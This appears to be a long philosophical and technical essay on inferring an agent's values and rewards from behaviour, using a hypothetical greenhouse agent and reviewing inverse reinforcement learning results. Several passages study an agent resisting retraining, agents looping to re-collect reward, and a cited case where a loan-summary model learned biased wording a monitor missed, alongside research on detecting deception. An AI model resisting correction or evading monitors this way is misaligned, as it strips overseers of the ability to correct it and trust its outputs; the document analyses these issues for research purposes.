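Rules raise a similar problem. In 1972, Foot pointed out that a man who ignores etiquette is rude whether or not he cares, but she thought etiquette gives him a reason to behave differently only if he wants people to think him well-mannered. She had come to think much the same about morality. In "Moral Beliefs" she had argued that everyone has reason to be virtuous, but she now said that a man who rejects morality can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". If she was right, someone can know what a rule requires, and apply it correctly to other people, without valuing anything it protects.

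### Five marks of a value

An interpreter can't directly observe what an agent sees as good, but these accounts suggest five signs to look for.

| Mark | What the greenhouse agent would do |
|---|---|
| Trade-offs | Give up some yield to keep like colours apart, but less readily as the cost rises |
| Persistence when the means change | Find another way to separate the pots if the staff lock its trolley |
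| Use in criticism and justification | Object to another agent's layout and give the colours as its reason |
| Defence against change | Try to avoid retraining that would make it ignore colour |
| Regret | Treat a mixed bay as a loss, even when mixing the colours was the best choice available |

**Trade-offs.** Suppose the agent moves a pot to keep like colours apart, but only if this loses less than 5 units of yield. That limit doesn't show that it values keeping them apart, because an agent that did so only to prevent disease would have a similar limit, and addicts often buy less of a drug when the price rises. The mark can also miss a value. An agent that kept like colours apart however much yield this lost would make no trade-offs, and might look like a machine stuck in a loop. The staff could make such an agent choose between putting one pair of red pots together itself and letting a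 conveyor put five pairs together. If it accepts one pair to prevent five, it is weighing outcomes. If it refuses, it may be following a rule but still value what the rule protects, as many people who would refuse to kill one person to save five value human life.

**Persistence when the means change.** This test is good at detecting habits. If the staff lock the trolley, an agent that has only learned a sequence of movements will probably fail, whereas one that wants the colours apart may use the conveyor or ask for help. But compulsions can pass the test too, since Quinn's man might buy a plug for a radio that lacked one. Some values fail it, because people can value an activity as well as its result. A gardener who loves arranging pots by hand won't be satisfied if a machine does it for her.

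One mark of a value is that its holders use it to criticise and justify what they do. The Pebblesorters criticise one another's heaps and give reasons that others accept. The greenhouse agent could do the same if it pointed out two red pots that touch and moved them when another agent complained. But an inspector can cite regulations without caring about them, and people often invent reasons for things they did out of habit. The mark also misses creatures that can't speak and people who struggle to explain their attitudes, like some of the Hopi whom Brandt questioned.

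**Defence against change.** Resistance to change helps to separate a value from an unwelcome urge, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict would gladly take a pill that removed his craving. The Pebblesorters overlook this resistance when they predict that an AI built to make heaps of 91 would see its mistake and rewrite its own aims. Such an AI would judge the change by how many heaps of 91 would result, and so would have a reason to reject it. But resistance doesn't show that an agent values what the retraining would remove. An agent that wants only a good crop would have a reason to resist being retrained to ignore colour if it thought that mixed colours spread disease and reduced the yield. An agent that does value separated colours might not resist, either because it cares more about letting the staff correct it or because it doesn't know that retraining is possible.

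**Regret** can be evidence that an agent values something. Suppose a burst pipe forces an agent that separates pots by colour to push them all into one corner. If it values the arrangement, it may record the mixing as a loss, separate the pots once the floor is dry, and suggest a second drain so that it won't face the same choice again. An agent with only a habit of separating colours would also separate the pots afterwards, so suggesting the drain is better evidence of a value. Regretting an act can also suggest that it came from an urge rather than a value, because people often regret giving in to urges. And an agent might value the arrangement but not dwell on losses it couldn't have avoided.

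The marks are most useful for ruling out particular explanations. A habit should fail when the agent has to use different means, and an agent with an unwelcome urge should not resist an offer to remove it. An agent that separates colours only to keep plants healthy should stop when it learns that colour has no bearing on disease. An agent that carried on through all three tests could still be like Quinn's man at times when his urge doesn't trouble him and he is resourceful in satisfying it. Whether such an urge is a value depends on whether valuing requires seeing something as good, and philosophers who reject that requirement would count it as one.

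### Marks that need language or reflection

An agent can show trade-offs and persistence without language or thinking about itself. A dog will cross a cold stream for a bone, but perhaps not an icy stream, and will look for a bridge if the water is too deep. Defence against change also requires the agent to recognise that something could alter its future conduct. Regret requires it to compare what happened with what might have happened. Simple criticism may need only a growl or a shove, but justification requires something like language, because the agent has to offer a reason that another can accept or reject.

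If values require attitudes to one's own desires, as Frankfurt's account suggests, or judgements about what is good, as Watson thought, then most animals have no values, and neither does a greenhouse agent that only moves pots. But the agent could still have a stable priority that it would pursue by new means, even if that meant giving up something else, and the staff would have to plan for that whether or not they called it a value.

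A system trained to continue human writing presents the opposite problem. People have written a great deal about what they cherish, condemn and regret, so the system can produce such writing on request. Suppose the greenhouse company adds a language model that reads the log of movements and writes the comments a devoted gardener might make. It generates praise for the separated colours, criticism of mixed bays and statements that it would hate to be retrained. These comments don't affect where the pots go. If the staff reprogrammed the trolley to sort by height, the model's comments would start praising layouts sorted by height.

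The staff could detect this arrangement by changing the speech and the movements separately. If they persuade the model that colour doesn't matter and the trolley goes on sorting by colour, the stated reasons don't control the movements. If they reprogram the trolley and the model protests, looks for ways to restore the old layout and sacrifices another of its goals to do so, it is no longer just commenting on the log. Even then, the model might be playing a gardener who cares about colours, and might drop the part when its instructions change. Stated trade-offs need the same care, since a model can write that it would give up a tenth of the crop for a tidy bay without ever having to do so.

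Training can also hide a model's values. Developers might train a model to say that it has no preferences and welcomes correction, and it could keep saying this regardless of what guided its choices elsewhere. Experiments that test whether a model's preferences are stable therefore have to compare its statements with its choices.

Philosophers would still disagree about a system that showed every mark of having values, in speech and action, under every test. An interpretationist would say that it had values, but Fodor would ask whether it had the right kind of internal structures, and Scheffler's account would also require it to have emotions. A system that produces the right words only when asked is much easier to judge, because even an interpretationist can predict its behavior better by treating it as an imitator.

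## What a rational agent's behaviour reveals about its rewards

Suppose the greenhouse agent knows how the greenhouse works, isn't merely reciting, and always takes the best action by its own standards. Suppose also that the staff know exactly what it would do in every situation. They still couldn't work out its reward function from its behaviour alone, because many reward functions would make the same behaviour best.

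### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward function and a program searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal control system could recover its objective. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, raised the problem in machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated it formally and gave three algorithms for it.

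Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A reward *t* steps away is worth γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward.

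An interpreter could imitate the agent by copying its policy. Cao and colleagues explain that this is often not enough because, as the economist Robert Lucas argued, people's patterns of behaviour change when their circumstances do. To predict what an agent will do in a new environment, an interpreter needs to know what it is trying to get.

Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Their condition can leave many reward functions possible. If the greenhouse agent's rewards depend only on the state of the pots and it can move them without penalty, separating the colours shows only that it finds separated pots at least as rewarding as touching ones. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the interpreter a single reward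 function, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the pots can be "touching" or "separated", and γ is 0.9. While they are touching, the agent can rearrange them, which separates them and gives a reward of −0.2, or wait, which gives 0. Once separated, they stay that way, and the agent gets 1 at every step. The separated state is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Rearranging the pots immediately is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.8, and never rearranging them is worth 0, so the best policy is to rearrange them immediately.

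A reward function that gives 0 for everything also fits this behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing either, since it amounts to a change of units. A third possibility is potential shaping, which replaces the reward *R* for a step from state *s* to state *s*′ with

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where the potential Φ assigns any number at all to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal.

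The extra terms cancel over time. The agent gains γΦ when it arrives in a state and loses Φ one step later, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. In the greenhouse, let Φ be 10 for separated pots and 0 for touching ones. The reward for rearranging becomes −0.2 + 9 − 0 = 8.8, and the reward for keeping the pots separated becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. All the reward now comes from rearranging, but rearranging at once is still best and still worth 8.8.

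### Adding a way to scramble the pots

The original agent seems to value the arrangement, while the shaped agent seems to value making it. To tell the two apart, the staff could add a button that scrambles separated pots so that like colours touch again. The original agent gets 0 for pressing it. The table compares the original agent with one that gets 8.8 for each rearrangement and nothing else, and with one that has the fully shaped reward.

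| Step | Values the arrangement | Paid only for rearranging | Fully shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while pots touch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrange | −0.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Keep pots separated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scramble | 0 | 0 | −10 |

An agent that values the arrangement won't press the button, because scrambling the pots and sorting them again is worth 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92, while leaving them alone is worth 10. An agent rewarded only for rearranging will scramble and re-sort them forever, because it gets nothing for leaving them alone. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It similarly learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

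The fully shaped agent leaves the button alone too. The formula subtracts 10 from its reward for leaving the separated state, so scrambling and re-sorting would yield −10 + 7.92 = −2.08, which is worse than 0. This penalty never applied before the staff added the button, so the agent's behaviour couldn't show whether it existed. The button reveals which agent is rewarded only for rearranging, but it can't distinguish between the other two. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing is known about the environment.

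### Choosing new environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Representational ambiguity would remain in every environment, as with a change of units, while experimental ambiguity can be removed by changing the environment. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square *y* that it passes on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rebuilt maze, the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which also indicates how much it values each.

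If an experimenter can build any environment, Amin and Singh show how to measure the reward of every state, up to a choice of units and zero point. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter offers the agent pairs of states and lets it remain for ever in whichever it prefers. As in a knockout tournament, each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.
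2. For each remaining state, the agent can either stay there or take a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 per cent chance of the worst state, its current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With 1,000 layouts, this would take about ten rounds to find the best, ten to find the worst and seven to place the others to within 1 per cent. But each round works only if the experimenter can see what the agent would do from every layout. Amin and Singh accept that nobody has such complete control over an agent's surroundings, so they also describe how to choose the most informative environments from a limited set. They simulated an agent on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even with the best single-maze method they tried,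 the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

Their guarantee also requires rewards to depend only on states. This excludes full potential shaping, because a shaped reward depends on the states before and after a step. It also excludes rewards for actions themselves, so the method would misdescribe a gardener who enjoys moving pots whatever the result.

Cao and colleagues let rewards depend on the action as well as the state, and consider agents that choose somewhat randomly in a known way. They prove that observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors under similar conditions, determines its rewards up to a constant. For example, if the trolley breaks and leaves the pots where they were, an agent that gets a reward of 8.8 for trying to rearrange them will keep trying, while one that values the arrangement will stop. A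 fully shaped agent will also stop, because its reward depends on where the pots end up. Cao and colleagues' result doesn't cover such rewards.

### Which ambiguities matter to an overseer

The choice of units doesn't affect anything the overseer needs to predict. The zero reward is also little cause for concern, because it fits every policy only by favouring none of them. If the agent chooses somewhat randomly between options of similar value, a zero reward implies that all its choices should be random, and steady colour-sorting is evidence against that.

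It matters whether an agent values an arrangement or is rewarded for the act of rearranging, because the second kind of agent will wreck its own work as soon as it can. This is ordinary underdetermination, in which the behaviour seen so far fits both explanations, and giving the agent a button that undoes the arrangement resolves it. But some tests of this kind are too dangerous to run, such as giving an AI control of a power station to find out whether it wants that control.

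The original reward and the fully shaped one predict the same choices in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. An overseer who only wants to predict the agent can therefore use either. An interpretationist can treat them as two descriptions of one value, though Fodor would still ask which one the network represents. The two rewards resemble Quine's "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", which no observation or question can separate, except that the agent's choices under a different discount factor, or its ranking of short stretches of behaviour, could separate the rewards.

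### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions would be consistent with unlimited data of various kinds. One kind is the behaviour of a noisy agent, which takes each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βQ*). Here *Q* is the value of taking that action and then acting as well as possible, and *β* measures the agent's reliability, as it did for the mouse seeking cheese.

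A noisy agent reveals more about its rewards than a perfect one. In the greenhouse, rearranging at once is worth 8.8 and waiting one step first is worth 7.92. If *β* is 1, the agent rearranges at once about 71 per cent of the time. If moving the pots reduced its reward by 5 instead of 0.2, it would do so about 60 per cent of the time. A perfect agent would rearrange at once in both cases, so the staff couldn't tell how much reward it lost by moving the pots.

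| Evidence | What remains open, according to Skalse and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A perfect agent's policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best in each state |
| A noisy agent's policy, with *β* known | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy rankings of complete histories | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for steps that can't be reached |
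| Noisy rankings of short stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Rankings of short stretches of behaviour can therefore distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. The original reward gives 1 for a step with the pots separated and −0.2 for a rearrangement, so it ranks the separated step higher. The shaped reward gives 0 and 8.8 for the same steps, which reverses the ranking. In most applications people do the ranking, but the greenhouse staff could show the agent two clips and ask which it prefers. They would have to trust its answer and assume that it considered only the rewards within each clip, not what would happen next.

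*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, as long as the environment stays the same, all the reward functions consistent with a noisy agent's policy rank every policy in the same order, so not knowing which one is correct is harmless. A perfect agent's policy reveals which policies are best, but usually not how the others compare.

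The remaining reward functions can lead to very different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the trolley separates the pots nine times in ten and otherwise leaves them touching. One agent loses 0.2 for each attempt. Another gains 0.8 for each success and loses 9.2 for each failure, which also averages −0.2, so the two behave identically. Then the trolley wears out and succeeds only one time in five. The first agent keeps trying, because a one-in-five chance of separated pots is worth 1.8 and it still loses only 0.2 per attempt. The second stops trying, because it now loses an average of 7.2 per attempt.

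Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the new environment's probabilities differ at all from the old ones, behaviour in the old environment is always consistent with some pair of reward functions that are 1 apart in the new one. This is a worst case, and many of the reward functions that produce it are highly contrived. An interpreter could reject those on the same grounds as Lewis's contrived desires. But hating failed attempts isn't contrived, and the staff might meet an agent that does.

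### When the interpreter has the wrong model of the agent

Every inference so far has relied on a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's rewards lead to its policy. Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong this model can be before the inferred rewards become misleading. Some errors are harmless. Misjudging *β* only rescales the rewards. An interpreter who assumes the noisy model will also correctly identify the best policy when the agent follows some other rule, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. But if the interpreter assumes that the agent is perfect, any error in that assumption can make the inferred rewards misleading.

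A small error about the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose the staff think γ is 0.9 when it is really 0.91. Shaping with a potential of −1,000 for touching pots and 0 for separated ones gives a reward of 100 for waiting, 999.8 for rearranging and 1 for keeping the pots separated. At a discount factor of 0.9, rearranging at once is still best, worth 1,008.8 against 1,000 for waiting for ever, so the staff could infer this reward from the behaviour they see. But at 0.91, waiting for ever is worth about 1,111 and rearranging only about 1,010, so an agent with the inferred reward would wait, whereas the real agent rearranges the pots.

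Skalse and Abate prove that for all the standard models, even a tiny error about the discount factor or the environment's probabilities can make the inferred reward differ from the true one by about half the scale. An interpreter who prefers small, simple rewards would avoid the huge numbers in my greenhouse example, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this preference always works. They also show that slight errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. That result is less worrying, because their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent to everything, and they expect such agents to be rare.

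Behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + *t*). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the effect with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it prefers the plan to going home, which is worth 0. After buying, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

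The agent's behaviour depends on how it handles this reversal. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and never buys the membership. All three have the same rewards and discount them in the same way.

Skalse and Abate prove that even an interpreter who knows exactly how such an agent discounts and plans usually can't work out what would be best for someone with the same rewards and a constant discount rate. An interpreter who wrongly assumes a constant rate may also find values that aren't there. A perfectly rational agent with a constant rate would buy a gym membership and go straight home only if it were rewarded for buying memberships or for going home from the gym. The interpreter would attribute one of these rewards to the naïve agent,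 which only wanted to be fit.

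## When the agent's beliefs and rationality are also unknown

An interpreter can tell that the naïve gym member wants to be fit only if she knows how the member plans. With an unfamiliar system, she usually has to infer both how it plans and what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that she can't do this from behaviour alone, even if she knows exactly what the system would do in every situation.

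### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it includes all of the agent's biases, false beliefs and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that an agent with this planner and these rewards would behave as observed.

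Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. The greenhouse agent's behavior is therefore consistent with any values, if we allow that it may be bad enough at pursuing them.

Putting the agent in new environments, as Amin and Singh proposed, doesn't remove this ambiguity. Their method assumes that the agent chooses what is best by its own standards. Without that assumption, a planner that ignores rewards can also reproduce whatever the agent does in the new environments.

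This matters to anyone who acts on a guess about the agent's rewards. Suppose the staff build a second robot to give the agent whatever it wants. The robot's regret is the most reward it could have secured for the agent minus the reward it does secure. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. If the largest possible regret is 20, nothing the robot does can guarantee a regret below 10.

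### Six explanations of one policy

Suppose the greenhouse agent's policy is to separate pots of the same colour whenever they touch, and otherwise to leave them alone. All of these pairs are compatible with it:

| Pair | What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Alien value | Like colours apart | Takes the best action |
| False belief, (*p*, *R*) | A large crop | Takes the action that would be best if colour spread disease |
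| Indifferent, (*p*_π, 0) | Nothing, since every reward is 0 | Follows the policy whatever its rewards are |
| Greedy, (*p*_g, *R*_π) | To do what the policy prescribes, which earns 1 each time | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy, (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | Not to do what the policy prescribes, which costs 1 each time | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed, (−*p*, −*R*) | A small crop | Takes the action that would be worst for its aim if colour spread disease |

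Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. An interpreter can construct them for any policy without learning anything about the agent.

The reversed pair is the false-belief pair with both the planner and the reward function negated. Given any reward function, −*p* does what *p* would do given the negative of that function, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The staff could reverse any other pair in the same way. An agent that loves separated colours and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates them and always does what it hates most. One error cancels another, as in Lewis's perverse interpretation.

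### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They then argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a few more lines to become a program for the policy.
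2. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a program for a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, these lines set all the rewards to 0 and tell the planner to ignore them.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small number of bits, *c*, longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The reversed pair is also within *c* bits of the original, because a program can reverse the planner and the rewards in a few lines.

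Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. For example, the greenhouse agent could want nothing in the even-numbered bays and want only to follow its policy in the odd-numbered ones.

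The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that short programs be enough for operations like reversing a reward function. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

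### What remains a conjecture

This proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. It doesn't show that they are simpler than the sensible pair, by which Armstrong and Mindermann mean the one that matches human judgements about rationality. Small differences in simplicity matter because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest and the degenerate ones were 40 bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible pair over each of them by about a trillion to one.

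Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one. They present this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it, all of them about humans.

- A sensible account of a person has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The account would have to specify how large this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
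- Judgements about rationality vary. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in some well-known gambles. Choosing one sensible pair therefore adds information that the policy doesn't contain.
- People have looked for a simple way to separate human preferences from human errors for a very long time without finding one.

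A reviewer of an earlier draft submitted to NIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, thought the central claim was probably true but needed more rigorous support, and asked for an upper limit on *c*. The arguments suggest that the sensible account of a person is complex, but a person's policy is also complex, and the simplest way to generate it might be to describe what the person wants and how they go wrong. The argument from variation is the most relevant because it implies that the policy doesn't determine which actions count as errors.

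The conjecture is less plausible for a simple machine. "Keep like colours apart, and plan well" may be the shortest description of everything the greenhouse agent does. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the whole policy, and simplicity would favour the sensible pair. But the sensible pair would be only a few bits shorter than the reversed pair, and the difference would depend on how easily "choose the best" and "choose the worst" can be expressed in the language. The simplest sensible explanation could also be false, because the agent might want yield and have a false belief that takes longer to describe than a preference for separated colours.

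### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that interpreters need normative assumptions (assumptions about what counts as rational or worth wanting) that they can't learn from observing behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must already share such assumptions.

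Researchers build several assumptions of this kind into reward inference, and these assumptions resemble principles that philosophers proposed for interpreting people. Assuming that the agent is nearly rational resembles the coherence part of Davidson's principle of charity. The assumption excludes the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, in which the agent does the worst it can by its own standards. The indifferent and greedy pairs remain possible, because an agent that wants nothing can't fail and one that wants only to follow its policy always succeeds.

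A model of human biases serves the same purpose as Grandy's principle of humanity. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Anyone who has done the same will conclude that the student underestimated the work. A program that assumed the student overvalued short-term rewards might instead infer that they enjoy writing late into the night, and might even delete the draft so that they could write it again.

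Lewis's presumption that people share basic values corresponds to a prior, which assigns each reward function a probability before the interpreter sees any behaviour. A prior can make the zero reward and the reward for following one's own policy very unlikely, much as Lewis's rule against contrived desires would.

The match between interpreting a person and inferring a reward function is imperfect. Davidson thought that if no interpretation made a creature mostly rational, it had no thoughts to interpret, but a reward-inference program typically returns a reward function for any behaviour, even behaviour that is only a leftover of training. Grandy's interpreter can use her own mind as the model without listing its biases, while a programmer has to specify the biases or give the program a way to learn them. Lewis judged Karl's beliefs partly by the evidence Karl had seen. Armstrong and Mindermann's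 planner combines false beliefs with all other errors, so a prior over rewards can't be used to tell whether an agent was misinformed or careless.

### Why these assumptions are riskier for an alien mind

Interpreters have good reasons to make these assumptions about people, because people are built alike and we usually find out when we have guessed wrong about a friend. Few of these reasons apply to an alien mind, and each assumption can cause a different mistake. If the staff assume that the greenhouse agent is nearly rational, they may mistake bad planning for a love of separated colours. If they assume that it has human biases, they may attribute its behaviour to a superstition it doesn't have.

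A prior that favours familiar rewards can hide alien values. Suppose the staff are initially 99 per cent sure that the agent wants only yield and has an odd belief about disease. If this explanation and one involving alien values predict the same behaviour, the staff will still be 99 per cent sure after a million observations.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that inferred rewards are very sensitive to small mistakes about the probabilities an agent expects. Suppose each attempt to rearrange the pots gives the agent a reward of −0.2. The staff think it expects the trolley to work 90 per cent of the time, but it expects 91 per cent. They could infer that it gains 100 from each success and loses 902 from each failure, because this also averages −0.2 at 90 per cent. But an agent that had those rewards and believed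 the figure was 91 per cent would expect to gain about 9.8 per attempt, and might scramble the pots just to try again.

Skalse and Abate note that limiting which reward functions are considered might avoid such results, but only if the true one is included. That is hard to guarantee for an agent whose values nobody has thought of.

### Predicting an agent that is rational and well informed

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much observers can infer if they do make strong assumptions. They assume that:

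- the agent acts on a model of how the world works;
- this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where observers watch it;
- it always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to the model;
- the observers can see the utility it is pursuing.

The observers know what the agent believes about the environment they have seen, but not what it believes would happen in a new one.

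In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Healthy blood pressure is found in 40 per cent of its patients, and for them A works half the time and B always works. The hospital then plans to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment with healthy blood pressure, so the AI might believe that a treatment would cure anywhere from none to all of them. It could expect A to work for 20 to 80 per cent of all patients, and B for 40 to 100 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the observers can't tell which treatment it will choose.

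Their main theorem generalises this example to any new setting where some features of the world are fixed at known values. Observers can rule out a decision if and only if the agent would expect some other decision to do better under every world model that fits the observations. In the example, if 90 per cent of the patients had already had healthy blood pressure and responded in the same way, the range for B would be 90 to 100 per cent and the range for A 45 to 55 per cent, so the observers could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

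Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the agent knows only that something will change, not how, the observers can't rule out any decision. Even when they know the agent's goal, they can't infer some of its beliefs. For example, they can't tell from its behaviour whether it thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group, which is one standard test of fairness.

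Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumption that matters most for alien values, that the AI is pursuing the result doctors measure. It might instead be pursuing its own idea of health. If that idea is closely related to the measured result in the data, the observers can still draw some weaker conclusions. If the relation is completely unknown, they can infer nothing about what the AI will do in the new setting. The greenhouse staff are in this position if they can measure yield but don't know how it relates to what the agent wants.

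### When both beliefs and drives are unknown

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that people who study language models cannot start from knowledge of either the model's beliefs or its drives. They discuss how to test methods for detecting strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Such a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the right label depends on what the model believes and wants.

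Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Animal researchers can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, Smith and colleagues write, "we are missing two 'legs' of the triad".

One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. The summaries alone don't show whether the model was planning to hide its reasons or had only acquired a reflex.

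A model's beliefs can also change with its instructions. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. They suggest that the instructions had changed its belief, in which case it was mistaken, not lying. But when the instructions gave it a role, such as secret service agent, telling it to stop role-playing almost always got it to call itself Gemini again. In a pure conversation, there are also no actions to compare with a model's words, and if two of its statements conflict, it isn't obvious which one expresses its belief.

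### Learning an agent's biases from data

Researchers could try to learn how an agent plans instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, misjudged their chances of slipping, or discounted the future inconsistently, and some also acted partly at random. A neural network learned how the agents turned rewards into actions while the researchers' program inferred the rewards. The researchers then calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned for the inferred rewards.

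| What the program assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0 |
| The agent is noisy but otherwise rational | 79.7 |
| Its way of planning is unknown, but the program starts from a perfect planner and adjusts it | 86.4 |
| Its way of planning is unknown, but its rewards in other tasks are known | 89.5 |
| Its way of planning is unknown, and nothing else is assumed | 2.6 |

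Learning the biases helped only when the program started from a normative assumption. The program without one, however, was better at predicting behaviour. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the program that started from a perfect planner. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the network could learn to imitate the agents without relying much on the rewards.

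These assumptions are hard to justify for an alien mind. Nobody knows its rewards in other tasks, and starting from a perfect planner is reasonable only if the alien mind plans fairly well. Using a fixed list of possible aims is no safer. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a system that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goals from its movements, after training on simulated agents whose mental states are known. The system assumes that agents take nearly the shortest path to their goals, and it can't learn beliefs or goals outside the sets the researchers defined. If the greenhouse agent's aim weren't in those sets, any goal the system inferred would be wrong.

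Beliefs can also be harder to infer than motives. In a navigation task in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers inferred agents' motivations almost perfectly from their behaviour, but identified their belief systems less than half the time. They suggest asking agents to explain their decisions, which could help a great deal if the agents are candid.

### Evidence about how the agent was built

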